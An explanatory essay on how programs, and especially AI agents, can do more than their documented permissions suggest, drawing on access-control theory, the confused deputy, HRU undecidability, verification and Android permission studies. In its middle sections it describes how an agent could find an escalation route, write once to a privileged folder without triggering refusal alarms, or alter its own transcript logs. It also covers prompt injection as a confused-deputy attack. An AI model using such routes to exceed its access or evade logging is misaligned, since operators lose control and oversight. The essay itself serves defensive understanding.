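# When an AI agent knows a computer's real permissions better than its operator

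## What a program may do and what it can do

A computer's operating system controls which files, devices and network connections each program may use. People who run computers rely on these permissions, and on the manuals and settings that describe them, to judge how much harm a program could do. The descriptions are usually incomplete, because software has behaviour that its makers never wrote down and programs affect one another in ways that no single manual covers. As a result, a program can often do more than people expect. Computer scientists have studied this gap since the 1970s, but AI agents add a new aspect to it. An AI agent is an AI model that acts on a computer over many steps by running commands, using tools or browsing. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up, gives it access and is responsible for what it does. An agent may have learned more about an operating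 system in training than its operator ever will, and it can study the particular machine as it works. This difference in knowledge was central to several incidents in 2026.

A program's documented permissions are what it may do according to the manuals, the settings and the operator's rules. Its permission surface is everything it can actually do with its access, directly or through other programs. An undocumented affordance is something a system allows that is missing from its documentation or from the operator's understanding of it.

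### The kernel, accounts and access lists

The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls memory, files and devices, and it relies on hardware to keep that control. *Operating System Security and Access Control* (van Oorschot, 2021) describes how early shared machines kept a "privileged bit". Only the supervisor program, the forerunner of today's kernel, ran with the bit set, and an ordinary program could set it only through an instruction that immediately handed control to the supervisor. An ordinary program therefore has to request a file on the disk from the kernel, which can deny the request.

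What a program may do depends on the user account it runs under. Each account has a number, which the system attaches to every process (a running program) that the account's user starts. Reiher's textbook chapter *Access Control* describes how the kernel handles a request to open a file. The kernel looks up which user owns the process, fetches the file's access-control list, looks for the user on it, and checks that the entry covers the kind of access requested, since a user may be allowed to read a file but not change it. If any step fails, the program gets an error. The designers of Unix, on which Linux is modelled, had so little storage that they cut the list to nine bits: read, write and execute permissions for the file's owner, for one group of users, and for everybody else.

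The purpose of a request plays no part in that procedure, and a program runs under the account of whoever starts it. On Linux, a new process inherits copies of its parent's user and group numbers, according to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*. On Windows, every process run on a user's behalf has a copy of a record of that user's identity, groups and privileges, according to Microsoft's *Access tokens*. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, illustrates the result with a game of Solitaire. The game needs only a window, some mouse clicks and perhaps one file for a saved game. But it runs with all its user's permissions, so it could search the user's email and sell what it found without breaking any of the system's rules.

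*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains why access control lists in practice name accounts rather than individual running programs. Administrators can name people and keep track of them, but processes start and stop all day. The paper uses the term "ambient authority" for access that a program exercises without selecting it. A Unix program, for example, presents no credential when it opens a file.

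AI agents inherit access in the same way. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's machine, with a checklist of 116 operating-system mechanisms. They found that these agents have no account identity of their own, so a user's request, a tool's output and the contents of a file can all lead to actions with the user's full access. In their experiments on three products (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI), access checks were built into individual tools, so a write that the file tool refused succeeded through the command shell. Sub-agents inherited the permissions of the agent that started them. Most of the 116 verdicts rest on documentation and design, and the experiments used one model and particular product versions, so some details will become outdated. The inheritance should last longer because it follows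 from how Linux and Windows start programs, unless the operator creates a separate account for the agent or runs it in a sandbox.

Confining an agent usually means running it in a sandbox, an environment meant to limit which files, programs and networks it can reach. A container is a sandbox whose programs see their own files and processes but use the same kernel as everything else on the host machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on a host machine and has its own operating system, with a separate kernel. To reach the host, a program inside it also has to get past the simulation, so a virtual machine is generally the stronger barrier, though it takes more computing resources to run. Either kind can have deliberate openings, such as a folder shared with the host or an internet connection.

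### Permission and authority

An access-control list records rights, which only partly determine the effects a program can cause. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which is what a program may do to the things it can access directly, from authority, which covers the effects it can cause either directly or through permitted dealings with other programs. In their example, Alice may read a certain file and Bob may not. If Alice reads the file and sends Bob the text, Bob has authority to read it, even though the file's access-control list does not name him. They adapted the distinction from work that Bishop and Snyder published in 1979. In a mailing-list exchange between Nicol, Karp and Miller (2026), Alan Karp gave the more everyday example of someone who has permission to call a service that updates a database and therefore has authority to make the update.

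Writers have used "permission" and "authority" differently. Miller and colleagues use "authority" simply for the ability to access a resource, and *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of both words. A permission surface is close to authority in Miller and Shapiro's sense, but they reason about models of systems and leave implementations aside. A permission surface also depends on how the software on the operator's machine actually behaves.

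Estimating authority requires knowing both how permissions are arranged (who may read, write or call what) and how the programs involved behave. The arrangement of permissions sets an outer limit. If no chain of permitted steps connects Bob to the file, Bob cannot get at it. If a chain exists, whether he can depends on how the programs along it behave. Permissions can also change over time, and Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in 1976 that for some sets of rules about changing them, no procedure can always determine what a program may eventually obtain.

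Take a program that may write only to one folder, D. Every night a job under the administrator's account runs whatever lies in D. The program's documented permissions are short:

- It may create and change files in D.
- It may not write anywhere else.

Its permission surface is longer:

- It can put any content it likes in D.
- Through the nightly job, it can have code of its own choosing run as administrator.
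- Through that code, it can read and change files all over the machine.
- Through the same code, it can rewrite the access-control lists, and so give itself lasting permission for everything else.

No software here is faulty, and nobody has broken a rule. The nightly job turns the program's right to one folder into control of the machine, yet the job is not listed among the program's permissions. If the administrator changed the job so that it only copied the contents of D to a backup disk, the program's authority would shrink to placing files on that disk, but its permissions would not change. Running the program in a container or a virtual machine would not help if D were shared with the host. The program would stay inside, but the host would still run its files every night.

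### The confused deputy

Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* recounts "a nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company kept its compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, in a system directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on which language features people used, and staff gave it permission to write in its own directory so that it could store them there. The same directory held the customers' billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

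Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds that none works. The compiler could reject file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could reject names in its own directory, but some people had legitimate access to files there, and the directory had no name yet when the programmers wrote the code. It could reject the billing file specifically, but the directory held other sensitive files and more might be added. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it and, on Hardy's account, became wrong when staff added the licence. To notice the problem, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

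The problem arose because the compiler had access from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and could not specify which one it was using for each operation. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, then found that some applications needed more than two. The rule for opening a file contained fourteen logical operators when Hardy last wrote it down. He preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. A user with no right to the billing file would then have no reference to it to give the compiler. Miller and colleagues agree, though they warn that a program that tries every capability it holds until one works can still go wrong. Most Unix-like systems still use the nine permission bits to decide whether a program may open a file.

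An AI agent can take either part in this story, though it is often the deputy. Li and colleagues class prompt injection as a confused-deputy attack, in which someone plants text in what an agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction, using the user's access. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined three software kits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks the details of a call, such as the amount or recipient, against a policy before carrying it out. In a demonstration on a mock payment system, LangChain's default path redirected payouts to an attacker's account. Mellafe Zuvic scripted the model's output for that test, so it shows how the software around the model behaves but not how often models would make such a call. Developers can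 add the missing check themselves.

But an agent can also be in the position of Tymshare's user, who had no right to the billing file but knew its name and knew of a program that would write to it.

### Where the gap comes from

Part of the gap between what a program may do and what it can do is undocumented behaviour. *Software Engineering at Google* gives the example of a hash table, a common way of storing a collection of items. Programmers know they should not rely on the order in which the items come out, but the items do come out in some order, and people write code that relies on it. The general rule is Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright: with enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever the documentation promises.

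The law explains why undocumented behaviour lasts. A maintainer who removes it breaks other people's software, so the removal has to be worth the damage. Some programming languages deliberately shuffle the order to stop anyone relying on it, and some code now uses the shuffling as a crude random-number generator. The same problem affects security. If a loophole has honest users, closing it harms those users, so the permissions a system really grants will not shrink to match its documentation unless someone restricts them.

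Other behaviour is documented, but the operator has never come across it. According to the credentials page of the Linux man-pages, a process can belong to as many as 65,536 additional groups, all of which count when the kernel checks access to files. Its user ID also helps determine which other processes it may send signals to and whose scheduling it may change. An operator who thinks accounts only control access to files will miss these powers over other processes. Reiher points out that an access-control list makes it easy to see who may use a given file, but to find everything that one user may reach, someone has to check every list on the system. An agent's operator usually needs to know everything the agent can reach.

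The rest arises only when parts are combined, as with folder D and the Tymshare compiler. Each part may have accurate and complete documentation even though nobody has documented the combination. Ten programs make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, not counting longer chains. A combination can also appear after the parts are installed. Tymshare's staff created theirs with one sensible change to a licence, so an inspection on the day they installed the compiler would have found nothing.

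An operator can learn a program's documented behaviour by reading the manual, but has to test the program to find undocumented behaviour. To understand what programs can do in combination, the operator needs something like a map of which program reads, writes or runs what, updated whenever someone changes one of the programs.

### How an agent comes to know more

Hardy does not explain how the user learned the name of the billing file. How an agent learns such a name determines what the operator can do about it.

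An agent may know from training what a system really permits. Language models learn from manuals, source code and forum threads, so they can know about a system's obscure behaviour before they ever run on it. By Hyrum's law, users come to depend on such behaviour, so it can survive long after someone described it online. Recall leaves no trace on the machine, and no file permission can block it. It is therefore safest for the operator to assume that the agent knows everything published about the software, and to reduce its access through a separate account, fewer rights, and the removal of any job that runs untrusted files as administrator. What the agent recalls may be out of date or wrong for this particular machine, but that offers little protection if the agent can check.

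An agent can often check what it is able to do by reading the system's settings, scripts, schedules and access lists. No training text mentions the nightly job on folder D, but the agent could find it in a readable schedule. Li and colleagues saw a harmless instance of such checking when they put a false date in a note. The date changed none of the agents' decisions in 30 runs, because a model that can run commands looks at the machine's clock. When a tool returned a false time, however, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs. To guard against this kind of reading, an operator can restrict which files the agent can open, keep passwords and keys off the machine, and log what the agent looks at. Hiding a name is a weaker measure. Miller and Shapiro note that only knowledge limits access to data, so anyone who can work out a private key has it. In Tymshare's case, somebody worked out or overheard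 the name of the billing file.

An agent can also learn what it can do by trial, and may discover possible actions that no text records and that the software's makers never noticed. Trial is the easiest of these routes to detect, because failed attempts produce refusals that the system can log. Operators can set an alarm on repeated refusals, cap the number of attempts, and run a new agent first in a virtual machine that contains nothing valuable and has no shared folders. The log must be stored where the agent cannot write. In the products that Li and colleagues studied, the agent's tools can modify the files that hold its transcript.

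An agent can also combine these routes, and then it may never trigger the alarm on refusals. If it recalls where such systems usually keep their schedules and reads the one on this machine, it may need only one attempt to write to folder D. The system permits that write, so the log of refusals stays empty.

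## Can the full list of permissions be worked out?

An operator who wanted to close this gap permanently could list every permission on the machine and every rule by which permissions change, then have a program work out what follows. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no program can do this for every system. Workable procedures exist for many restricted systems, and AI has recently made it much easier to prove things about individual pieces of software. But every such result depends on a correct description of the system, and an agent may know facts that the operator left out.

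### The access matrix

Harrison and colleagues model a computer's permissions as a table called the access matrix. Each row stands for a subject, such as a running process, and each column stands for an object that subjects act on, such as a file. Subjects have columns too, because one process can have rights over another. Each cell holds the rights that the row's subject has over the column's object, such as "read" or "own". A file's column is therefore its access-control list, and a subject's row shows everything it may reach directly.

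The table changes only through commands. A command first checks whether certain rights are present in certain cells. If they are, it carries out a fixed list of steps, each of which enters or deletes one right, or creates or destroys one subject or object. Commands have no loops or branches, and they cannot check that a right is absent. Harrison and colleagues argued that this is enough to express almost every protection scheme proposed by then. They wrote out Unix's file permissions as an example, though they ignored the superuser, the administrator account that those permissions do not restrict.

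Take three subjects, Ann, Ben and Cal, one file, Payroll, and two commands adapted from the paper:

- **Confer.** A subject that owns a file gives another subject the right to read it.
- **Indirect read.** If one subject has the "indirect" right over a second, and the second may read a file, the first also gets the right to read it, and loses that right when the command ends.

Ann owns Payroll. Cal has the indirect right over Ben, perhaps because Cal is a backup program that copies whatever Ben works on. Ann wants Ben to check a figure, so she runs the first command to let Ben read the file. Cal then runs the second command.

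| Subject | Right over Ben | Right over Payroll at the start | After the first command | During the second command | After the second command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | none | own | own | own | own |
| Ben | none | none | read | read | read |
| Cal | indirect | none | none | read | none |

Ann made one decision, about Ben, and it let Cal read the payroll. Someone inspecting the table between commands would never see this, because Cal's cell is empty both before and after the second command. Harrison and colleagues still count it as a leak, since a real program would copy the data while it had the right.

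Their safety question is whether any sequence of commands, however long, can enter a given right in a cell that did not already hold it. If none can, the starting table is "safe" for that right. Such a leak may be harmless, because any useful system lets people share things. The paper therefore suggests leaving trusted subjects out of the test. Ann could share the file with anybody, but everyone trusts her not to, so to check her decision one would put "read" in Ben's cell, delete Ann's row and ask whether the right can still spread. Here it can, through Cal. If Cal had no indirect right over Ben, neither command could run and the answer would be "safe".

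Three subjects and two commands are easy to check by hand. But when commands can also create subjects and files, the table of permissions can grow without end. A program that tries one sequence of commands after another will eventually find a leak if there is one, but may never stop if there isn't.

### Why no general procedure exists

The proof shows that a table of permissions can behave like a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. A Turing machine has a strip of cells with a symbol in each, a head that sits over one cell, and a finite number of internal states. At every step, the state and the symbol under the head determine what the machine writes in that cell, which way the head moves and which state comes next. A Turing machine can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. Mathematicians had known since the 1930s that no procedure can determine, for every Turing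 machine, whether it will ever enter a chosen final state.

Harrison and colleagues encode such a machine in the matrix as follows:

- Every cell of the strip becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps them in order.
- The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself.
- The machine's current state becomes another right of this kind, and only the subject under the head has it.
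- The last subject also has a right called "end", to mark where the strip stops.

Suppose the strip reads W, X, Y, Z, with the head on the second cell and the machine in state q. When the machine reads X in state q, its rule is to write Y, move left and enter state p. The matching command checks that the first subject owns the second and that the second has the rights q and X over itself. It then replaces those two rights with Y and gives the first subject the right p over itself. The strip now reads W, Y, Y, Z, with the head on the first cell. When the head moves right past the end of the strip, a similar command creates a new subject. At most one command can run at any point, so the table goes through exactly the same steps as the machine.

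The machine's final state is also a right, and it enters the table only if the machine reaches that state. A procedure that always answered the safety question could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no procedure can do.

Harrison and colleagues also showed that some systems cannot have a reliable checker, even one written specially for them. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can run any other machine's program from their own strip. Encoding one of these gives a fixed set of commands for which no algorithm can answer the safety question for every starting table.

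Real computers have limited memory, so in principle a program could check every table that can arise, but there can be far too many. A table with 20 subjects, 50 objects and 4 kinds of right has 4,000 possible entries. Each can be present or absent, so there are 2^4000 different tables, a number with more than 1,200 digits. The paper shows that even when commands cannot create anything, the safety question is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Nobody has found a fast method for problems that hard.

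The theorem does not rule out analysing a particular machine. Harrison and colleagues draw a comparison with programming languages. No algorithm can determine for every grammar whether some sentence has two readings, but designers routinely prove that the grammars of actual languages allow no such sentences, because they keep to a class of grammars that they can check. Harrison and colleagues assumed that people who verify operating systems had already realised that they would likewise have to work on individual systems or restricted classes.

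### Systems simple enough to check

The paper gives one such class, systems in which every command performs a single step. The argument is that the shortest series of steps to a leak contains no unnecessary ones. Deleting a right should never help, because no command can check that a right is absent. Creating many subjects doesn't help, because a new subject starts with no rights and the same command cannot give it any. Each remaining step adds a right to a cell that lacks it, and the table has a limited number of cells. With g kinds of right, and S subjects and O objects at the start, the paper's limit on the number of steps is g(S + 1)(O + 1) + 1. For 5 kinds of right, 10 subjects and 100 objects, that is 5,556.

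Tripunitara and Li found and repaired a gap in this argument in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. The original proof assumed that rights can only accumulate, but a system can delete a right from a cell and enter it again, which counts as a leak under the original paper's definition. The class is still decidable, but it is too narrow for practical use, as Harrison and colleagues conceded. Even Unix falls outside it, because a program that creates a file becomes its owner in the same command.

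Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, made much more progress by fixing the rules in advance. Their approach, now known as the Take-Grant model, represents the system as a diagram of points joined by arrows, and each arrow is labeled with the rights it stands for. A subject with the "take" right over another party can copy any right that party has, and a subject with the "grant" right can give the other party any right the subject has. Subjects can also create new points and give up rights, and nothing else can change the diagram.

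Under these rules, the safety question becomes a search for a path. If every point is a subject, one subject can obtain a right that another already has when a chain of take and grant arrows connects them. If Ann has the grant right over Ben, and Cal has the take right over Ben, Cal can gain the right to read anything Ann can read. Ann can also gain Cal's read rights, whichever way the arrows point, because subjects who cooperate can create a go-between and pass rights through it in the other direction. A computer can search for such a chain in time proportional to the size of the diagram, even if subjects can create unlimited new points.

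The method assumes that everyone on the chain cooperates, so "can obtain" means "could obtain in the worst case". This is sensible for an operator who does not know what an agent will try, though it will raise some false alarms. Other realistic schemes also have efficient checks. For an early model by Graham and Denning, in which owners hand out access to their files, an algorithm answers the question in time that grows with the cube of the input size. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, describes how Minsky and Sandhu later explored the border between decidable and undecidable systems.

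For most operators, writing down the commands is harder than running an algorithm to check them. In the matrix, the nightly job on folder D from the previous section would be a command that gives control of the machine to any subject that may write to D. Even the simplest check would find this danger at once if the command were listed, but the best check would report that the system is safe if the command were left out.

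### Programs in states that nobody designed

The access matrix also treats programs as if they did only what their makers intended. Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017) describes what happens when they do something else. The term "weird machine" is older than that paper, and Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces it to talks about attackers who use carefully made inputs to find and then program a kind of computer inside their target.

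Dullien starts with the machine the programmer had in mind. A login program, for instance, is meant to have a handful of states: waiting for a name, waiting for a password, logged in, and refused. Each input is meant to move it between these states in a way the programmer chose. The program makes a general-purpose processor imitate this small machine, but the processor and its memory can be in vastly more states, most of which correspond to nothing in the design. Dullien calls these weird states.

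A program can enter a weird state through a programming mistake, such as writing past the end of the memory set aside for a name, or through a hardware fault that flips a bit. It usually keeps processing input as before, but its data no longer makes sense in the original design, so each new input moves it from one weird state to another. The inputs then act as instructions for a computer that nobody built on purpose, called the weird machine. Dullien defines an exploit as a program for this machine that does something the original design was supposed to rule out, such as logging in without the password.

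This enlarges the permission surface in a way that no list of commands would show. A flawed program can do things that appear nowhere in its source code, with all the access of the account it runs under. For example, an outsider could use a flaw in the Solitaire game from the previous section to read the player's email.

Dullien also shows that a fault need not lead to an exploit. The paper compares two versions of a small server that stores secrets under passwords, and lets an attacker flip any one bit of the server's memory. The attacker can exploit the version that keeps its data in linked lists, where each item records the location of the next. The other version uses a plain fixed array, and Dullien proves that the flipped bit gives the attacker no useful advantage over guessing passwords. The analysis concentrates on corrupted memory and leaves out problems that are present by design,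 such as the nightly job on folder D.

### What machine-checked proofs cover

If a program could never enter a weird state, the problem would not arise. Formal verification aims at guarantees of this kind. Someone writes a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must always or never do, and then proves that the program meets it. A small program checks every step of the proof.

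The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose team completed the main proof in 2009. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines to cover 8,700 lines of C code. seL4's designers based its protection rules on a variant of Take-Grant, which let them reason about how rights spread, and later proofs connected the access controls to the code itself. Few other kernels come as close to fully answering the 1976 question.

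Few projects could do the same when each line of code needed 23 lines of proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this, since a language model can keep trying proofs and the checker will reject the faulty ones. Within a year this had largely happened. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that took a few weeks and used Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The project started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. Those tests showed only that none of the inputs tried caused a crash, whereas Claude's proofs showed that no input up to a certain size could.

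The Google project *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) did something similar for the reference software of the Signal messaging protocol. Its agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof.

| Software | What the proof establishes | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 (the 2009 proof) | The C code always behaves as the specification describes | The compiler, the parts written in assembly language, the start-up code and the hardware are correct |
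| 123 libraries | 239 test programs exit without a crash, memory error or failed assertion on any input under 64 MB | A model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, one thread of execution, and a fixed amount of memory |
| Signal's library | Security properties of the protocol, such as authentication and the secrecy of past messages, hold for the unmodified machine code | About 26,000 lines of specifications and of a model of 64-bit Arm processors |

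The details for the 123 libraries come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), which adds that the proofs do not show the libraries to be free of other bugs. A test program enters a library at one point and uses only part of it, and another program may use the rest. The proofs also apply to code compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that few servers use. The same library compiled for an ordinary Intel or AMD chip, which uses the x86 design, is a different sequence of instructions and would need its own proof. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reported a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V, and believed it was the first such proof published.

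The project's libraries were already part of Google's OSS-Fuzz, which continuously runs fuzz tests on open-source software, but Claude still found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. An operator who learns what a program can do by trying it out will probably miss at least as much.

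But a proof covers only what its specification states. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the difficult part, now that AI writes the proofs, is choosing what to prove and under which assumptions. Their employer sells verification services, so they have a commercial interest in this claim, but the Tymshare compiler case supports it. A proof that the compiler never crashed and always wrote its debugging output to the file the user named would not have protected the billing records. To prevent the loss, someone would have had to think of the billing file and include it in the specification.

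So proof can prevent many of the surprises caused by faulty code. It prevents far fewer of those caused by correct programs that combine badly, unless someone specifies and proves properties of the whole system, as the seL4 team did for a kernel.

### Processors that differ from their manuals

A proof about machine code needs a mathematical description of the processor. If the description leaves out something the chip does, the theorem still holds for the description, but the operator's machine may behave differently.

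Christopher Domas, a security researcher, searched x86 processors for undocumented instructions in 2017. An x86 instruction can be up to 15 bytes long, which allows about 10^36 combinations, far too many to try. Domas wrote a program that skipped most of the combinations that differed only in the data they carried, which left around 100 million. The program ran these and compared the chip's response with the output of a disassembler, which translates machine code into readable instructions using the published documentation. Domas found undocumented instructions on chips from Intel, AMD and VIA, as well as errors in disassemblers and in software for running virtual machines. On one chip, which Domas did not name, a single instruction from an ordinary program froze the whole processor.

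Most of these instructions are probably harmless. The search established that they exist, but working out what each one does takes longer. It also showed that the manuals of the most widely used processors were incomplete. A person outside the companies could discover this with an ordinary computer and some patience, and so could an agent that is free to run its own code.

RISC-V has a published, open specification, but many companies make RISC-V chips, and each can make its own mistakes. In 2024 researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany ran the same short pieces of code on RISC-V processors from several makers and compared the results. One difference led them to GhostWrite, a flaw in the XuanTie C910, a processor from Alibaba's chip company T-Head. Certain faulty instructions on that chip write straight to physical memory and bypass the checks that keep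 programs apart. Any program, whatever account it runs under, can use them to change any part of the machine's memory, including the kernel's.

On such a chip, the access matrix no longer describes what programs can do, because every program can rewrite the memory where the kernel keeps its copy of the permissions. Containers would not help, because they rely on the kernel. Proving that a library handles its own memory correctly would not help either, because another program could overwrite that memory. The flaw is in the hardware, so no software update can repair it. Operators can switch off the group of instructions that includes the faulty ones, but this disables about half of the chip's instruction set.

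The CISPA researchers found GhostWrite without a complete and correct manual by comparing chips with one another. This approach would miss a mistake that all the makers made.

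## Android's permission documentation, checked against the system

Researchers have tried to count all the permission requirements missing from the documentation for Android, Google's operating system for phones. In 2011 the documentation listed requirements for 78 of the functions that apps can call, but testing showed that 1,259 of them checked for a permission. Researchers also found apps that obtained protected data without the permission it was supposed to require.

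### How Android checks an app

A desktop program usually runs with all its user's access, but Android gives every app its own account, so by default an app can open only its own files. For most other things, such as the camera or the contact list, it needs permissions, which the developer must declare in a file that comes with the app. Early versions of Android showed users the declared permissions at installation, and users could accept them all or cancel. Since Android 6, the system has granted "normal" permissions, which carry little risk, without asking. Apps should request "dangerous" ones, such as location, while they run, according to *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026). A third group is in practice available only to apps that come with the phone.

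*Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) traces how Android checks permissions when an app calls one of the system's functions. The app calls a library inside its own process, and the library passes the request to a system process, which has unrestricted access and does the work. The system process should first check that the app has the right permission. A check in the library would be useless, because an app can skip the library and contact the system process directly. The kernel enforces a few permissions, including internet access, through Linux groups instead.

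Android has no central list of which function needs which permission. Google's programmers write each check into the code where they think it belongs. If they forget one, any app can use the function. Felt and colleagues thought the documentation was probably so thin because there was no single policy to document.

### Calling the functions to see what they check

Felt's team, at the University of California, Berkeley, modified Android 2.2 to log every permission check and called as many functions as they could. A testing tool called Randoop tried functions in different sequences, using the results of successful calls as inputs for later ones. This covered 60% of Android's 16,732 public and private functions. Many of the rest needed particular inputs or a particular order, so the team wrote a second tool whose tests a person could edit, which raised coverage to 85%. To confirm the results,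 they ran the tests with and without each permission.

Of the 78 requirements in the documentation, six did not match the system. One named a "dangerous" permission where a "normal" one was enough. Another named a permission that did not exist, and five of the apps in the study requested it anyway. The team could not tell whether the documentation or the code was wrong. If the documentation was right, some of the mismatches may have been security flaws.

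The ratio of sixteen to one is a little unfair to Google, because the 1,259 functions include 428 internal ones that Google advised developers not to use, although apps could call them, and 15 that a phone manufacturer had added. Excluding both groups leaves 816, still more than ten times the documented number. The documentation also mentioned some permissions in its descriptions of whole groups of functions, without specifying which functions needed them.

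There were errors in the other direction too, because fifteen of Android's 134 permissions guarded nothing in Google's version of the system. One of them was called "brick", slang for making a device permanently unusable, and commentators had often cited it as especially alarming.

### Apps that asked for too much

The team used their map to build Stowaway, a program that compares the permissions an app requests with the functions it calls. They studied 940 apps, 40 by hand and 900 automatically. Stowaway flagged 323 of the 900 (about 36%) for requesting at least one permission they did not need. Some apps choose which function to call only while running, which makes their code hard to analyse. Among the 795 apps without this problem, the share was 33%, or about 30% after correcting for false alarms.

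Felt and colleagues attributed most of this to confusion. More than half of the over-requesting apps had only one unnecessary permission, and 94% had four or fewer, which doesn't suggest that developers were requesting as many as they could. Developers chose permissions with plausible names, copied wrong advice from message boards, or forgot to remove permissions they had used for testing. Many also misunderstood how apps work together. Of the apps that requested the camera permission unnecessarily, 81% used the phone's own camera app to take pictures, and only the camera app needs permission for that. In Miller and Shapiro's sense, these apps already had the authority to take pictures without the permission.

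Developers also had a reason to ask early. If an update requested new permissions, Android would not install it automatically.

An unnecessary permission does no harm while the app behaves well, but anyone who takes over the app through a flaw gets that permission too. People who write lists of permitted commands for coding agents are similarly tempted to allow a few extra so that nothing breaks.

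### Why the later maps disagreed

Stowaway's map took a lot of manual work, and much of it would have to be repeated for every new version of Android. *PScout* (Au, Zhou and colleagues, 2012) avoided this with a program of the same name that analyses Android's source code. The program finds every permission check and works backwards to every function that could lead to it. It processed the 3.4 million lines of Android 4.0 in 33 hours, and it handled four versions without modification. For Android 2.2 it produced 17,218 pairs of a function and a permission, compared with Stowaway's 1,259.

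Most of that increase turned out to come from PScout's method rather than from Android itself. Backes, Bugiel and colleagues (2016), in *On Demystifying the Android Application Framework*, built a third tool, Axplorer, which starts from the functions that apps can reach and works forwards. For Android 4.1.1 they counted 1,012 pairs, while PScout's published map had 32,304. PScout had counted some functions up to five times because they appear in several layers of the code, included internal functions that no app can call, and followed routes through the code that the system never takes. The two maps were much closer for documented functions, with 352 in Axplorer's and 469 in PScout's. But PScout's map listed 58 documented functions as needing three or more permissions, while Axplorer's listed four. Backes and colleagues checked the disputed cases by hand and found none that needed more than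 three.

Au and colleagues acknowledged that they had no "ground truth" to compare their map with. They estimated that up to 7% of the pairs used by real apps might be wrong. Such errors matter for security because a false entry records a permission check that doesn't exist. Stowaway's entries were reliable, but its method missed any function that the team could not get to run.

Dawoud and Bugiel still considered the problem unsolved in *Bringing Balance to the Force* (2021), five years after Axplorer. In the newest attempt, *Bamboo* (2025), Hu, Liu and colleagues gave the Java functions in Android's source code to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024, and asked it which ones needed permissions. The model then helped write test apps, which the researchers ran on a simulated phone. Analysing one version of Android took about 25 hours and cost about $50.

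| Map | Android version | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stowaway | 2.2 | Calling the functions | 1,259 functions |
| PScout | 2.2 | Tracing source code backwards from the checks | 17,218 pairs |
| PScout | 4.1.1 | The same | 32,304 pairs |
| Axplorer | 4.1.1 | Tracing source code forwards from what apps can reach | 1,012 pairs |
| Bamboo | 15 | A language model reading source code, with tests | 3,265 functions |

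For Android 15, Google's programmers had labelled 1,076 functions with their permissions in the source code, while the public web documentation labelled 165. The web figure excludes pages that mention a permission only in ordinary text, so it makes the documentation look worse than it is. Hu and colleagues also included private functions, so their total shares some of PScout's weakness. For Android 6, their map lacked 269 of the 1,198 functions that an earlier tool had identified. Google has improved its labelling since Android 7, when the source code had 65 labels and the website had 13, but a large gap remains, and nobody has measured it exactly.

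Outsiders have repeatedly made fuller maps of Android's permissions than the official documentation provides, and the latest map required only public source code and a cheap model. A current AI agent could presumably do the same for any system whose source code it can read.

### Data obtained without permission

These maps cover only routes to data where the system checks permissions. Reardon, Feal and colleagues (2019), in *50 Ways to Leak Your Data*, looked for apps that used other routes. They ran 252,864 versions of 88,113 apps from the US Google Play store, each for ten minutes on a modified phone while a program tapped and swiped at random. They recorded everything the apps sent over the network. If an app sent protected data that it had no permission to read, it had probably obtained the data some other way, and the researchers reverse-engineered examples to find out how.

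They found two kinds of route to the data. A side channel is a route that the permission system doesn't check. A covert channel needs two cooperating apps, one of which has permission to read the data and leaves it where the other can pick it up.

The covert channels came from software kits, ready-made code that developers build into their apps. When an app had permission to read the phone's permanent identification number, kits from two Chinese companies, Baidu and Salmonads, saved a copy of the number in shared storage. Other apps with the same kit but without that permission then used the copy. The researchers saw 13 apps do this, and 159 contained the code.

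The most widespread side channel was in the game engine Unity, which read the phone's network hardware address through an old Unix function that Android did not restrict. The researchers saw 42 apps do this without the required permission. The code was in 12,408 apps, 748 of which lacked the permission.

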